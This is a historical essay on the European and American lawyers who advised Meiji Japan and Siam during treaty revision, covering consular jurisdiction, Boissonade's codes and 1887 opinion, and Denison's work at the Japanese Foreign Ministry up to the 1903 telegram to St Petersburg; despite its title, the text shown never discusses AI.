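# Foreign legal advisers to Japan and Siam, and whether people could rely on hired AI representatives

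## Unequal treaties and why Japan and Siam hired foreign lawyers

Between the 1870s and the 1930s, the governments of Japan and Siam (today's Thailand) employed a succession of European and American lawyers to draft legal codes, advise ministers and argue with foreign governments on their behalf. Much of this work aimed to end the unequal treaties, nineteenth-century agreements that gave Western powers legal and tariff privileges in an Asian state without giving that state equal privileges in return. A state holding such privileges was called a treaty power, and the effort to replace the old treaties with equal ones was called treaty revision. Japan completed treaty revision in 1911 and Siam in the late 1930s.

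### The treaties of the 1850s

Siam signed before Japan. Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, went to Bangkok in 1855, planning to leave if he got no treaty and return after consulting the British admiral. Numnonda argues in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* that King Mongkut's negotiators knew what they were giving up and thought the concessions were necessary to keep Siam independent.

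Article II of the *Treaty of Friendship and Commerce between Great Britain and Siam* ("The World and Japan" Database) put British subjects under a consul at Bangkok, who would punish British offenders by English law. This right of foreigners to answer to their own consul instead of the local courts was called consular jurisdiction, or extraterritoriality. Article VIII limited the duty on imports to 3 per cent of their market value. Article X entitled Britain to any privilege that Siam had granted or might later grant to another nation. Article XI allowed revision after ten years, but only through commissioners from both sides, so Siam could ask for changes but could not end the treaty on its own.

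These terms did not seem burdensome at first. Few Britons lived in Bangkok, and Numnonda points out in *The First American Advisers in Thai History* that a 3 per cent duty covered the needs of a simple state. The duty became a problem when Siam wanted railways and ministries and could not raise the money from customs. Taxing foreigners in other ways was also difficult. In a supplementary agreement of 1856, which The Edinburgh Gazette printed that September, the British diplomat Harry Parkes obtained a promise that British subjects would pay only the land tax and customs duties unless the British consul approved another tax.

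In July 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul at Shimoda, used news of Britain's war in China to press the Japanese shogun's government into a treaty. Article VI of the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, sent Americans who committed offences against Japanese people to American consular courts. A schedule set import duties at 5 per cent for some goods, 35 per cent for liquor and 20 per cent for most others. Britain, Russia, France and the Netherlands had similar treaties within three months. In 1866 Parkes, by then British minister in Japan, led the foreign envoys in cutting import duties to a uniform 5 per cent.

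Later figures give some idea of how much the treaties held down Japan's import duties. According to Ericson's *Western "Money Doctors" in Early Meiji Japan*, the average duty was still 3.91 per cent in 1893. By 1913, two years after Japan regained the freedom to set its own duties, it was 19.81 per cent.

### How a dispute ran

Bowring's wording on disputes had the consul hear them "in conjunction with the proper Siamese officers", but did not specify who prevailed if they disagreed. Tarling (1965), in *Harry Parkes Negotiations in Bangkok 1856*, quotes the Queen's Advocate, one of the British government's own lawyers, who found the clause "so vague as to be scarcely intelligible". Parkes's agreement replaced it with a plain rule that the defendant's nationality decided which court heard the case.

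Suppose that a Siamese miller in 1860 sold rice worth 600 dollars to a British shipper, who refused to pay. Because the defendant was British, no Siamese judge could hear the case, and the miller had to take his claim to the British consul, who sat as judge. According to Suthiwartnarueput's *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, the consul had to call in two to four British subjects as assessors for any claim above 500 dollars. The assessors gave their opinion and the consul decided. A Siamese official could attend and ask for copies of the proceedings, but had no say in the result. If the miller lost, he had fifteen days to appeal to the Supreme Court in Singapore, which was also British.

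If instead the shipper has paid and the miller has not delivered, the shipper complains to his consul. The consul takes the complaint to the Siamese authorities, who decide the case alone while he observes.

The rule formally treated both sides alike, but the judge in the miller's case was also the official responsible for British interests in Siam, and some other consulates were much worse. According to Numnonda, in 1898 the French consul found a man guilty of a brutal street assault and sentenced him to imprisonment until the court rose. When the head of the police asked why, the consul answered that he did not believe the man was guilty. Two years later the Italian consul-general refused to issue a warrant against two countrymen whom the police had caught in a burglary. He begged the police commissioner to drop the matter as a personal favour, and admitted that he knew nothing of criminal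 procedure. Numnonda chose these cases as examples of abuse, so they do not show how consular courts usually worked, but the Siamese had no court of their own in which to challenge them.

In Japan the dispute extended beyond individual verdicts to whose laws bound foreigners. Parkes held that British subjects in Japan could be punished only for breaking British law, so they could, for example, ignore the quarantine rules Japan drew up in 1873. According to the reference work American Foreign Relations, the United States and the Netherlands disagreed, holding that Japanese laws could apply to foreigners as long as the consul tried and punished offenders. Britain later softened its position.

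### How the privileges spread

Bowring had negotiated for a few British merchants. Over the next forty years Britain took Burma and France took much of Indochina, and people from both regions who lived in Siam legally became British or French. A protégé was a person, often Asian, whose registration with a foreign consulate put him outside the local courts' jurisdiction. Numnonda puts the number of British Asian subjects in Siam at about 10,000 in 1892 and the number of French subjects at some 6,000 in the 1890s. Many were Shans, Lao, Cambodians or Chinese who were hard to tell from Siamese. They could sue in the local court as Siamese but, when sued, produce a certificate and ask for their consul, who might be several days' journey away.

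Consuls had reasons to grant protection generously, because each protégé enlarged their country's stake in Siam. In 1904 local officials arrested a man called Ploy for wounding another man. Ploy first said that he was in the navy, then produced a French certificate identifying him as a Cambodian. The Siamese found that he and his father had both been in their navy for over ten years, and that he had a serviceman's tattoo on his wrist. Siam gave him up after the French consul insisted. Britain accepted a limit on protection in an agreement of 1899, reprinted in the Directory and Chronicle (1914). Under it, a registered Asian subject could pass the status to children born in Siam but not to grandchildren.

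The most-favoured-nation clause, Article X in Bowring's treaty, also multiplied the treaties' effects, because a privilege granted to one treaty power passed to the rest. Siam had about fifteen such treaties and Japan more than twenty. Jaluzot's *Les traités inégaux japonais, de leur signature à leur renégociation* explains that Japan's clause applied automatically, covered every subject and required nothing in return. It was also one-sided. American negotiators had offered to extend it to Japanese people in the United States, but the Japanese side declined, partly because Japanese law then forbade them to go abroad and partly because its negotiators did not know the techniques of international law.

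Concessions accumulated from treaty to treaty. Austria-Hungary had almost no trade with Japan in 1869, but its treaty of that year became the most important because the most-favoured-nation clause extended its terms to the other treaty powers. Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues note in *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (1999) that Parkes had supplied the draft and used it to widen foreigners' exemption from Japanese courts.

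The same clause made the treaties very hard to undo one at a time. When a Japanese mission under the statesman Iwakura Tomomi toured the West from 1871 to 1873, the Americans seemed willing to revise their treaty. The government in Tokyo then learned from Max von Brandt, a German diplomat who had negotiated one of Japan's treaties for the other side, that anything Japan conceded to the Americans in exchange would also go to all the other powers, without those powers giving anything in return. Iwakura dropped the American talks.

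### What the treaty powers asked for

The powers' stated reason for keeping their courts was not wholly a pretext. Japanese officials in the 1850s commonly tortured suspects, and Japan had no properly published criminal or civil code. The implied bargain was that a country could regain its jurisdiction once it had codes and courts that Western governments recognised.

In 1890 Britain agreed in principle to revise its treaty with Japan, provided that Japanese courts waited five years before trying foreigners and that the new codes had worked satisfactorily for a year before that period ended. The two countries signed the new treaty in 1894, and consular jurisdiction in Japan ended in 1899. Similarly, around 1910 the US State Department thought it was too early to give up its consular court in Siam before Siam had finished its codes, which it did not do until 1935.

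Some foreigners did not find Japan's new codes "satisfactory." Cortazzi and colleagues report that foreign merchants in the Japanese ports complained that the codes followed continental Europe and left out the English jury. In 1892 a former Yokohama lawyer told a London congress that Japan could not count as fully modern until it abandoned the Japanese language. Good codes were probably necessary for treaty revision but not sufficient. Jaluzot gives much of the credit for the 1894 revision to Britain's wish for an ally against Russia. But without codes, Japan and Siam had no answer to the powers' objection to revision, and in 1870 no one in either country had the training to write codes that a European foreign ministry would accept.

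### What a foreign lawyer could do

Language was the most obvious need. The British admiral who negotiated at Nagasaki in 1854 had relied on a shipwrecked Japanese sailor who spoke poor English. In 1858, Harris and the Japanese made the Dutch version of their treaty binding, though Dutch was neither side's language. Alexander von Siebold, a German who had come to Japan as a teenager and interpreted for the British legation, entered Japanese service in 1870. He later assisted with the treaty talks in Berlin in 1881 and the successful ones in London in 1894.

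Legal reasoning mattered because the obstacles lay in how treaty clauses were interpreted. Britain read the most-favoured-nation clause as unconditional. The Americans held that a power claiming a concession had to match what the first power had given in return for it, and from the 1880s the Japanese government made acceptance of the American reading one of its main aims. To press for it, Japan needed someone who could argue from treaty practice in terms that diplomats in London would take seriously.

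Foreign advisers could also give Japan access to foreign leaders. George Williams, a former American customs official whom the Japanese Finance Ministry employed from 1871 to 1875, told President Ulysses Grant about Japan's tariff in a single conversation. By Williams's account, Grant had not known that a treaty fixed Japan's duties, thought it unjust, and invited a proposal from the Japanese government. A revised American treaty followed in 1878, but it had little effect because the other powers would not go along.

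Neither Siebold nor Williams was a lawyer, and the Harris treaty, which allowed Japan to hire American "scientific, naval and military men", did not mention lawyers. The Japanese government turned to lawyers as the dispute moved from ports and customs to legal codes and courts.

### The job, and the words for it

The advisers were hired as well-paid employees. Edward Strobel, a Harvard professor who went to Bangkok in 1903, signed a two-year contract, renewable if both sides agreed, for £3,000 a year plus a house and his passage. He was General Adviser, the title of the Siamese government's senior foreign adviser from 1892, and had the diplomatic rank of minister plenipotentiary. In Tokyo, the Scottish banker Alexander Shand earned 450 yen a month in his first year, when the highest Japanese officials earned between 400 and 800.

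Foreign advisers were hired only to advise. Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, the Belgian jurist who was Siam's first General Adviser, wrote in 1899 that the office did not involve "any particle of executive power" and that his functions were "merely consultative", though he could offer advice unasked. Employers sometimes rejected the advice they received. When Japan let its national banks issue notes that holders could not exchange for coin, Shand objected in writing and warned of inflation. The responsible official overruled him, and inflation followed.

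King Chulalongkorn of Siam complained that his country's own men were not lazy or incapable but lacked knowledge. In a letter of 1899, which Numnonda translates, he wrote that employing foreigners was "like having ready-made textbooks". In Japan the hired foreigners were called "live machines", a phrase the historian Hazel Jones used as the title of her 1980 book about them. Both phrases suit employees who are used for a while and then let go. The Japanese Finance Ministry, for example, had 27 foreigners on its payroll in 1874, two in 1889 and none by 1893, as Japanese who had trained abroad or under men like Shand took over.

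Japan as a whole hired hundreds of Western experts in the 1870s and 1880s. For Siam a British Foreign Office paper gives a count by nationality for 1907:

| Nationality | Foreigners in Siamese service, 1907 |
|---|---|
| British | 126 |
| German | 36 |
| Italian | 12 |
| French | 5 |
| Belgian | 5 |
| American | 4 |

Danes, Swedes, Norwegians, Japanese and Dutch also worked for the Siamese government. Americans were among the smallest groups, but they held the top advisory post because Siam preferred to fill it from a country with no colonies bordering its own territory. Lawyers were a small part of the total. The Directory and Chronicle (1908) lists a judicial adviser, a legislative adviser and three assistant legal advisers at the Ministry of Justice, and a Japanese jurist, Tokichi Masao, on the Supreme Court. Japan had been free of consular jurisdiction for nine years by then. Siam was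 slower than Japan to stop relying on foreign employees. In 1930, the British foreign secretary still counted 64 British subjects in official Siamese posts (Hansard, 1930).

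## Gustave Boissonade in Japan, 1873–1895

Gustave Boissonade, a law teacher from Paris, worked for the Japanese government for 22 years and drafted its penal code, its code of criminal procedure and its first civil code. Japan put the two criminal codes into force and abandoned the civil code. In 1887 he wrote an opinion against the foreign minister's plan for treaty revision, and opponents of the plan secretly printed his opinion.

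### From Paris to the Ministry of Justice

Japan turned to French law largely because France had codified its law. *Le rôle de la France dans l'enseignement du droit au Japon* (1994) quotes Boissonade's explanation that England had no complete modern code, American law differed from state to state, and only France had a full set of codes. Etō Shinpei, the justice minister in 1872, was in such a hurry that he considered applying French law unchanged in Japan. According to Traces de France's *Le bras de la justice française* (2017), he told his translator, Mitsukuri Rinshō, to work fast and not worry about mistakes. Mitsukuri had no French–Japanese dictionary and had to invent legal terms. He asked to study in France, but Etō did not want to lose him for long and proposed bringing a French lawyer to Japan instead. Georges Bousquet, a young Paris advocate, arrived in 1872, and Boissonade followed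 in 1873.

Boissonade was 48 and had never held a chair. Jaluzot (2026), in *Boissonade et la modernisation doctrinale en France au XIXe siècle*, recounts that he passed the competitive examination for law teachers in 1864, on his third attempt. In Paris he stood in for other professors, teaching comparative criminal law and then political economy. He took no visible part in politics during the revolution of 1848, the coup of 1851 or the Paris Commune, but his closest colleagues were liberals, among them Édouard Laboulaye. Laboulaye's circle studied the history of a legal rule and its foreign versions in order to improve it, and Boissonade did the same. In 1871 he found that almost every country gave a widow or widower some share in the dead spouse's property, and he drafted a bill to bring French law into line.

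Charles Giraud, a jurist who had presided over two prize competitions that Boissonade won, recommended him to the Japanese diplomat Sameshima. So did a group of Japanese officials studying law in Paris. The Ministry of Justice employed him on three-year contracts, at first mainly to teach. Other offices soon competed for his time, including the Foreign Ministry, the army and the government's legislation bureau, according to the National Diet Library's document guide *Politics and law*. His salary was 14,000 yen a year, when a police officer earned 8 yen a month.

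Much of Boissonade's work was routine. When officials asked him about consular jurisdiction, he told them to read the treaties first and come back with questions about particular articles. He then went through examples of what to do in cases the treaties did not cover.

### The Peking talks of 1874

Within a year of arriving in Japan, Boissonade was working on a dispute with China. In 1871 Taiwanese tribesmen had killed sailors from the Ryukyu Islands, whom Japan regarded as its subjects, and in April 1874 Japan sent troops to punish the tribes. China objected. Ōkubo Toshimichi, one of the most powerful men in the Japanese government, went to Peking to negotiate and chose Boissonade as his legal adviser.

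The two governments disagreed about what made a territory theirs. Mavropoulos (2018) explains that Chinese officials admitted they did not control the tribal lands, but did not think they lost sovereignty by leaving a territory ungoverned. The Japanese replied that under European international law, land without effective government belonged to nobody, so Japan had been free to act there. This argument predated Boissonade's involvement. In October 1872 Charles DeLong, the American minister in Tokyo, had told the Japanese foreign minister that Taiwan was "floating", and Charles LeGendre, an American adviser at the Foreign Ministry, had also encouraged the idea. By the time Boissonade joined Ōkubo, Japan had already acted on the argument and needed to defend it.

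The talks ended in October 1874, when China agreed to pay 500,000 taels of silver and Japan agreed to withdraw. Kirby's *Robert Beadon and the Japanese Jury System Debate of 1878–1880* calls the settlement successful and says that it added to Boissonade's prestige. In 1876 he became the first foreigner to receive the Order of the Rising Sun, second class. *The Japanese Invasion of Formosa, 1874* (2026) judges that neither the expedition to Taiwan nor the talks fully succeeded. The agreement did not mention the Ryukyu Islands, and China and Japan continued to dispute them. Mizuno's *Qing China's Reaction to the 1874 Japanese Expedition* (2009) describes how British mediators also took part, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to Boissonade.

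### The criminal codes and the jury

Boissonade began drafting the code of criminal procedure in 1877, and the government enacted it together with his penal code on 17 July 1880. Japan's criminal codes since 1868 had mostly followed Chinese models. The new penal code divided offences into three grades, as French law did, and a different court tried each grade. Boissonade also campaigned against torture, the use of which had been one of the treaty powers' better reasons for keeping their own courts. A revised code of criminal procedure replaced his in 1890, while the penal code lasted until 1908.

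The reform Boissonade cared about most, a French-style jury for serious crimes, was in his draft but was not adopted. Ten jurors, drawn by lot, would have sat with three judges. The presiding judge would question the defendant and the witnesses, then ask the jurors yes-or-no questions, such as whether the accused had done the act and whether he had an excuse. A simple majority would be enough to convict, and a tie would mean acquittal.

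Inoue Kowashi, one of the officials who had recommended Boissonade in Paris, set out to remove the jury from the draft. He argued that juries replaced expert legal reasoning with the prejudices of the crowd, let criminals off, and cost more than a country in Japan's position could afford. Boissonade replied that any fair criminal procedure needed a jury to balance the interests of the individual against those of the state. He added that every major Western country except the Netherlands had one, so the powers would not revise the treaties unless Japan had one too. This second argument was likely to worry ministers, who were preparing a new round of treaty talks.

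In late 1879 the board reviewing the draft received a third opinion, which advised against adopting the jury for the time being. Kirby establishes that its author was Robert Beadon, an English barrister in Japanese service. Inoue Kowashi lent the opinion to the board's chairman, who thanked him for it the day after it was dated. The board kept the jury in the draft, but the cabinet removed it within a month. Japanese historians generally think Beadon's opinion was crucial, though Kirby notes that the cabinet's exact reason is still unknown. Boissonade concluded that ministers thought the jury premature, and he urged them to return to it later. Japan had juries between 1928 and 1943.

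Boissonade was wrong about the treaties, since Britain agreed in 1894 to give up consular jurisdiction in Japan even though Japan had no juries. He seems to have sincerely believed in the jury, but he also presented it as a diplomatic necessity, and few Japanese officials could judge whether he was right. By consulting Beadon, the officials at least learned that foreign experts disagreed about the jury's merits.

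### Inoue Kaoru's bargain

The foreign minister in the treaty crisis was Inoue Kaoru, who was not related to Inoue Kowashi. From 1882 he negotiated with the treaty powers as a group in Tokyo. This avoided the most-favoured-nation problem that had stopped the Iwakura mission, but he then needed terms that all of them would accept.

Under the terms discussed at the conference that opened in 1886, foreigners would come under Japanese law, and Japan would open the whole country to them for residence, trade and property. In return, Japan would appoint foreign judges to its courts and submit its new codes to the powers. Britain and Germany proposed the draft on jurisdiction.

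The model was Egypt, where consuls had also judged their own nationals. Egypt's mixed courts, in which Western judges outnumbered Egyptian ones, took over civil cases between Egyptians and foreigners. The Japanese had known about these courts for years. According to *Consular Courts and Japan during the Early Meiji Era* (Fukushima, 1980), the Egyptian foreign minister, Nubar Pasha, had recommended them to a member of the Iwakura mission in Constantinople in 1873, and a Japanese translation of their rules followed in 1874. Japanese jurists had also asked Boissonade to lecture on the history of consular jurisdiction and on Islamic law.

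Inoue Kaoru had a reasonable case, because a foreign judge in a Japanese court, unlike a consul, would be appointed by Japan and apply Japanese law.

Boissonade submitted his opinion against the plan in June 1887. He objected that the draft demanded too many concessions from Japan for what it offered. He also objected in principle to the foreign judges, arguing that an independent state that put foreigners on its bench gave up the independence of its judicial power. He warned that a country that had lost control of its courts would go on to lose its national independence.

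His point about the courts was stronger than it may look. Under the old treaties, consuls had authority only over their own nationals, so an American buyer who accused a Yokohama silk dealer of delivering bad silk had to sue before Japanese judges. If the new courts had worked like Egypt's, a mostly foreign bench would have heard the case, giving foreign judges authority over Japanese people in their own country. Once foreigners could trade anywhere in Japan, such cases could also arise far from the treaty ports.

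The warning about national independence was more speculative. Britain had occupied Egypt by 1887, which may have made the warning easier to believe, but Egypt's debts and an army revolt did more to cause the occupation than its mixed courts did.

### How the opinion got out, and what it changed

Like Boissonade, the justice minister, Yamada Akiyoshi, and the minister of agriculture and commerce, Tani Tateki, opposed the plan. *Treaties Revision Problem during Minister of Foreign Affairs Inoue's Ministership Part 6*, a Foreign Ministry file listed by the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), contains the opinions of all three men, Inoue Kaoru's own paper to the cabinet, and separate rebuttals of Tani and Boissonade. On 26 June a Japanese diplomat in Germany was still writing to Inoue Kaoru about how to allot the judges. In July the government postponed the conference indefinitely,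 and in September Inoue Kaoru resigned.

The arguments then spread outside the government as opposition groups secretly printed pamphlets. One of these, *Seitetsu Yume Monogatari* (roughly, "A Western Sage's Dream Tale"), combined the objections to the plan with attacks on the government by Itagaki Taisuke, a leader of the movement for popular rights, and others. From the end of 1887 the authorities arrested about fifty people, including the politician Hoshi Tōru.

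Accounts differ on how much Boissonade's opinion mattered. The Japanese embassy in France says in *Gustave Boissonade, le père du droit moderne japonais* that it set off the opposition that led the government to abandon the plan. Fukushima says that a movement against the plan had already arisen all over Japan, and that the opinion "made the movement more violent".

The sequence of events supports Fukushima's account more than the embassy's. Two ministers opposed the plan for their own reasons, and the National Diet Library dates the pamphlets to after the talks had stopped, so the pamphlets cannot have stopped them. Boissonade probably had more effect within the government. Supporters of the plan could not easily dismiss him as a nationalist or as ignorant of Western law, and Inoue Kaoru's side thought his opinion worth a separate rebuttal.

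Boissonade's opinion did not end plans for foreign judges. 大石 (Ōishi), in *大隈条約改正交渉再考*, a study of the negotiations under the next full-time foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, shows that Ōkuma's officials first left out the foreign judges and the handing over of the codes. Their draft then moved back towards the framework of Inoue Kaoru's last conference draft, and Inoue remained an influential adviser. Ōkuma's plan collapsed after he lost a leg in a nationalist's bomb attack in October 1889. The same hostility had defeated both plans, which suggests that Boissonade strengthened the opposition in 1887 but did not create it.

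### Whom Boissonade served

Boissonade's opinion went against a minister whose department he also advised. But his contract was with the Ministry of Justice, and the justice minister supported him. He advised several departments that disagreed with each other, so he could not have been loyal to all of them.

Boissonade probably did not oppose the draft to serve France, even though Britain and Germany had proposed it. French residents would have gained as much as other foreigners from having Western judges, so protecting French interests in Japan would have been a good reason to support it.

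His own interests were more mixed. He took a risk by opposing one of the most senior men in the government when he had about a year and a half left on his contract. But the government put off treaty revision until it had finished its codes, which made the civil code he was drafting more urgent. The Ministry of Justice later had his contract renewed for five years from December 1889 because the code was still incomplete, though he could hardly have counted on that in June 1887.

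The best explanation is probably his view of law. He based his objection on what any independent state must keep for itself, and he would presumably have said the same about France. He also taught natural law, the doctrine that some legal principles hold everywhere, whatever a government enacts. 岩谷 (Iwatani, 2026), in *ボワソナード・ウィグモア・慶應*, recalls studying those lectures at Keio University in Tokyo about a century later. The same convictions had led him to press for the jury against his employers' wishes. So he did serve the Japanese state in 1887, but he followed a French liberal's idea of what a state should be. Many Japanese nationalists wanted the same thing that year for other reasons.

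### The civil code

The civil code took longest. Mitsukuri and a colleague had finished a draft in 1878, but it was close to a literal translation of the French code and proved unworkable. Boissonade began a new draft in 1879 and spent ten years on it. He wrote in French, his Japanese colleagues translated, and a Japanese committee drafted the part on the family. In the meantime, a rule of 1875 required judges to follow reason and equity where there was no custom. In practice they often looked to the French civil code for both.

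The government published the code in 1890, and lawyers and politicians disagreed over whether to bring it into force on schedule or delay it. Critics complained that it ignored Japanese customs and rested on French law. They also disliked remaking Japanese law to please the treaty powers, according to *第一議会前夜の山田顕義と条約改正交渉*, a study of Yamada's part in treaty revision. *Le rôle de la France* calls the complaint about customs unfair, because Japanese lawyers had written the part of the code where custom mattered most, and Boissonade had borrowed from Belgian and Swiss law as well as French. It attributes the delay mainly to the decline of French influence among leaders who disliked French liberalism. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Diet had already postponed the commercial code, drafted by the German Hermann Roesler, in December 1890.

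On 30 April 1892 Boissonade wrote to the foreign minister, Enomoto Takeaki, giving three reasons not to postpone his civil code. One was that Japan could not revise the treaties without a civil and a commercial code. He had used much the same argument for the jury in 1879, also in support of his own draft. This time he was closer to the truth, since the British treaty of 1894 made the end of consular jurisdiction depend on working codes. The Diet postponed his civil code anyway, and it never came into force.

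A new committee of three, all Japanese, began again in 1893. They arranged their code on the German plan, with general provisions at the front, but two of them had studied law at Lyon, and the committee kept a good deal of French law from Boissonade's text. Boissonade went home in 1895, discouraged, and died at Antibes in 1910. Japan completed the new civil code in 1898, a year before the consular courts closed.

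## Henry Willard Denison in the Japanese Foreign Ministry, 1880–1914

Henry Willard Denison, an American lawyer, became legal adviser to the Japanese Foreign Ministry in 1880 and held the post until he died in 1914. When he started, foreign consuls still tried their own nationals in Japan, and treaties fixed its import duties. Japan had ended both restrictions by 1911. By then it had also annexed Korea, and Denison had helped to word the treaty clause that removed an obstacle to annexation.

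### From the consular court to the ministry

Denison grew up in New England, worked for a newspaper printer as a boy and later became a customs clerk at the US Treasury. He studied law in Washington while he worked there, according to the Portsmouth Peace Treaty website's *Henry Willard Denison, Son of Lancaster, Counsel to the Japanese Foreign Ministry*. In 1869 he went to Yokohama as American vice consul. His main duty was to prosecute cases in the consular court, which was part of the system that the Japanese government later hired him to help end.

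In 1875 Denison asked John Bingham, the American minister in Tokyo, to help him find a post with the Japanese government. His consular contract ended in 1876, and he practised law in Yokohama until May 1880, when the Foreign Ministry hired him with Bingham's recommendation. Denison had far less academic standing than Boissonade, but he had seen from the inside how a treaty power ran its court in a Japanese port, and few other lawyers the ministry could have hired knew as much about that.

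### Drafting, precedents and a pupil

The ministry first asked Denison to explain *Elements of International Law*, a textbook by the American jurist Henry Wheaton that officials all over East Asia used. After that he mostly drafted telegrams, treaty clauses and notes to foreign governments in English, and he advised on which form to use. A government with a complaint could, for example, send a signed note, a slightly less formal note verbale, which is unsigned and written in the third person, or a memorandum that only set out facts and arguments.

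The ministry also relied on his memory. According to Hattori's *The Russo-Japanese War, World War I and the Washington Naval Conference*, a chapter of a biography of the diplomat Shidehara Kijūrō, people said that Denison knew by heart every diplomatic precedent since the new government took power in 1868. That was probably an exaggeration, but such knowledge was valuable in a ministry whose head changed at least eight times between 1900 and 1914, because a new minister could ask Denison what Japan had told the British ten years before.

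Shidehara, who later served as foreign minister and prime minister, was Denison's best-known pupil. In March 1904 he returned from a posting in Korea to run the ministry's telegraph division, which coded and decoded its messages, and he lived near Denison. Almost every morning the two men walked around the Imperial Palace for half an hour or more while Denison talked about drafting, politicians and past negotiations.

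Much of what historians know about Denison's methods comes from Shidehara's recollections of these talks, which he wrote down decades later. Shidehara was careful about facts, and Kiyosawa Kiyoshi, a writer on diplomacy who worked with him in the 1940s, thought his memory was outstanding. But Shidehara could also make himself the hero of a story. He claimed that during the peace negotiations of 1905 he had held up a government order on his own responsibility and so saved southern Sakhalin for Japan. Hattori finds it hard to believe that such a junior official would have done that.

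### Ōkuma's plan

Denison's part in treaty revision is easier to trace in the papers of the time. Inoue Kaoru's joint conference with the treaty powers collapsed in 1887, and Ōkuma Shigenobu, who became foreign minister the next year, decided to negotiate with each power separately. Ōishi attributes this strategy largely to Denison and Hatoyama Kazuo, who headed the ministry's investigation and translation bureaus.

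The most-favoured-nation clause had ruined separate talks in 1872, so the two men turned to the conditional reading of the clause, which the Americans already accepted. Suppose Japan let American merchants trade in the interior, and the United States accepted Japanese courts in return. On the British reading, British merchants could then trade in the interior too and still answer only to their consul. On the conditional reading, Britain would have to give up its consular courts too. If enough countries signed on those terms, a power that held out would have its merchants shut out of places where their rivals could trade.

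Ōkuma also hinted that Japan might denounce the treaties. Ōishi traces that tactic mainly to another American, Edward House, a journalist who advised Ōkuma from outside the ministry. So two Americans supplied much of the strategy, including the legal argument and the threat to denounce the treaties.

Aoki Shūzō, the vice-minister, credited Denison with an even larger share in the plan itself. A letter of about September 1889 reports him as saying that he, Denison and others had drawn up the plan and laid the whole table, leaving Ōkuma only to pick up the chopsticks. The remark had passed through two other men before it reached the letter, and Aoki was also claiming credit for himself. But it fits the rest of Ōishi's evidence that the officials did most of the preparation.

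The final plan restored the foreign judges whom the early drafts had left out, so the idea of including them may not have been Denison's, but he kept working for a minister who had accepted it.

The British legation did not expect Ōkuma's talks. On 30 December 1887 one of its secretaries, John Gubbins, wrote a memorandum predicting that Japan would not reopen negotiations for two or three years. He thought its politicians were too divided and its treaty with China was an obstacle. Chinese residents of Japan had their own consular jurisdiction and paid low duties, and China had refused to give these up. If the Western powers conceded a higher tariff, Chinese merchants could undercut everyone else. Gubbins also noticed that Japan wanted to end consular jurisdiction at home but keep its own in China, and he was not surprised that the Chinese had refused.

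He was wrong about the timing, since Ōkuma opened talks in November 1888, but he was right about Japanese politics, which ended the plan within a year.

Britain then moved towards Japan's position. Ōishi, in a second study covering Aoki's time as foreign minister, finds that the British were afraid Germany or another power might win influence over a weak Japanese government, and that Japan's first parliament, the Diet, might push that government into denouncing the treaties. Britain therefore dropped its demand for foreign judges and quickly offered a draft of its own. Denison's argument about the most-favoured-nation clause had little to do with this change. The prospect of denunciation, which House had urged Ōkuma to exploit, seems to have worried the British more.

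### The treaties of 1894 and 1911

Mutsu Munemitsu, who became foreign minister in August 1892, led the successful negotiation. As minister in Washington in 1888, he had signed a treaty with Mexico, Japan's first equal treaty with a Western country. He spent about a year preparing a plan, which the cabinet approved on 8 July 1893. Under the plan, foreigners could travel, live and trade anywhere in Japan. In return, the powers would give up their consular courts and the special settlements where their nationals lived. The new treaties would take effect five years after signature.

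Aoki, by then minister in London, negotiated with Lord Kimberley, the British foreign secretary. The Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Archives, in notes to a 2024 exhibition, describe how Japanese politics nearly wrecked the talks. A group in the Diet wanted to enforce the old treaties strictly, which would have confined foreigners to their settlements. Around the same time, thugs attacked a British missionary named Shaw in Tokyo, and a policeman ignored his calls for help. Aoki reported on 30 December 1893 that the affair had stalled the negotiations. But Mutsu had defended the opening of the country in a speech to the Diet the day before, and the government dissolved the Diet on the 30th. The British chargé d'affaires wrote to Mutsu the next day to praise the speech, and the talks recovered.

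Aoki and Kimberley signed the treaty in London on 16 July 1894. The text was in English ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*). The two governments exchanged ratifications in Tokyo on 25 August. Other powers signed similar treaties, and consular jurisdiction ended in 1899. Britain also agreed that the most-favoured-nation clause would bind both sides in future.

Denison worked closely with Mutsu on treaty revision, but he did not lead it. The Diplomatic Archives credit the revision to Mutsu, earlier foreign ministers, Japan's new legal codes and Britain's rivalry with Russia. That seems about right, because a legal adviser could make sure that an English text meant what the minister wanted, but he could not dissolve the Diet or change Britain's relations with Russia.

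The new treaties still did not give Japan tariff autonomy. Komura Jutarō, who became foreign minister for the second time in 1908, set up a committee that October to prepare the next revision. By then Japanese officials did most of the expert work. Wakatsuki Reijirō, the vice-minister of finance, chaired the group on the general tariff, and Prime Minister Katsura Tarō ran the Finance Ministry himself to support Komura. Shidehara studied foreigners' rights to own land and the perpetual leases they still held in the old settlements. He was also responsible for consulting Denison, who was not on the committee.

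Japan signed a new commercial treaty with the United States in February 1911 and so recovered its tariff autonomy. Cortazzi and colleagues note that the 1911 treaty with Britain, Japan's ally since 1902, also recognised this autonomy but included concessions to Britain.

### The telegram of July 1903

Denison's best-documented piece of drafting came between these two successes. Russia had not withdrawn its troops from Manchuria, in north-eastern China, as it had promised China and other countries, and Japan feared that it would move into Korea next. In July 1903 Komura, then in his first term as foreign minister, told Denison to draft instructions for Kurino Shin'ichirō, the Japanese minister in St Petersburg, who was to propose negotiations.

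According to Shidehara, Denison later told him about the conversation. Denison had first suggested a sentence on the importance of avoiding war at all costs, in effect asking Komura whether the government wanted peace or was prepared to fight. Komura answered that, as he had been told, the result of the negotiation would decide whether there was a war. Denison took this to mean that the government had made up its mind, and started writing.

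Shidehara was puzzled, and asked whether the instructions should not depend on whether the government was determined to fight. Denison agreed, but said that a government that wants to avoid war can sensibly use threats, because the other side may back down, while a government determined to fight should write as mildly as possible. Once the fighting starts, it will want to publish its papers and win foreign sympathy, and an angry phrase would count against it.

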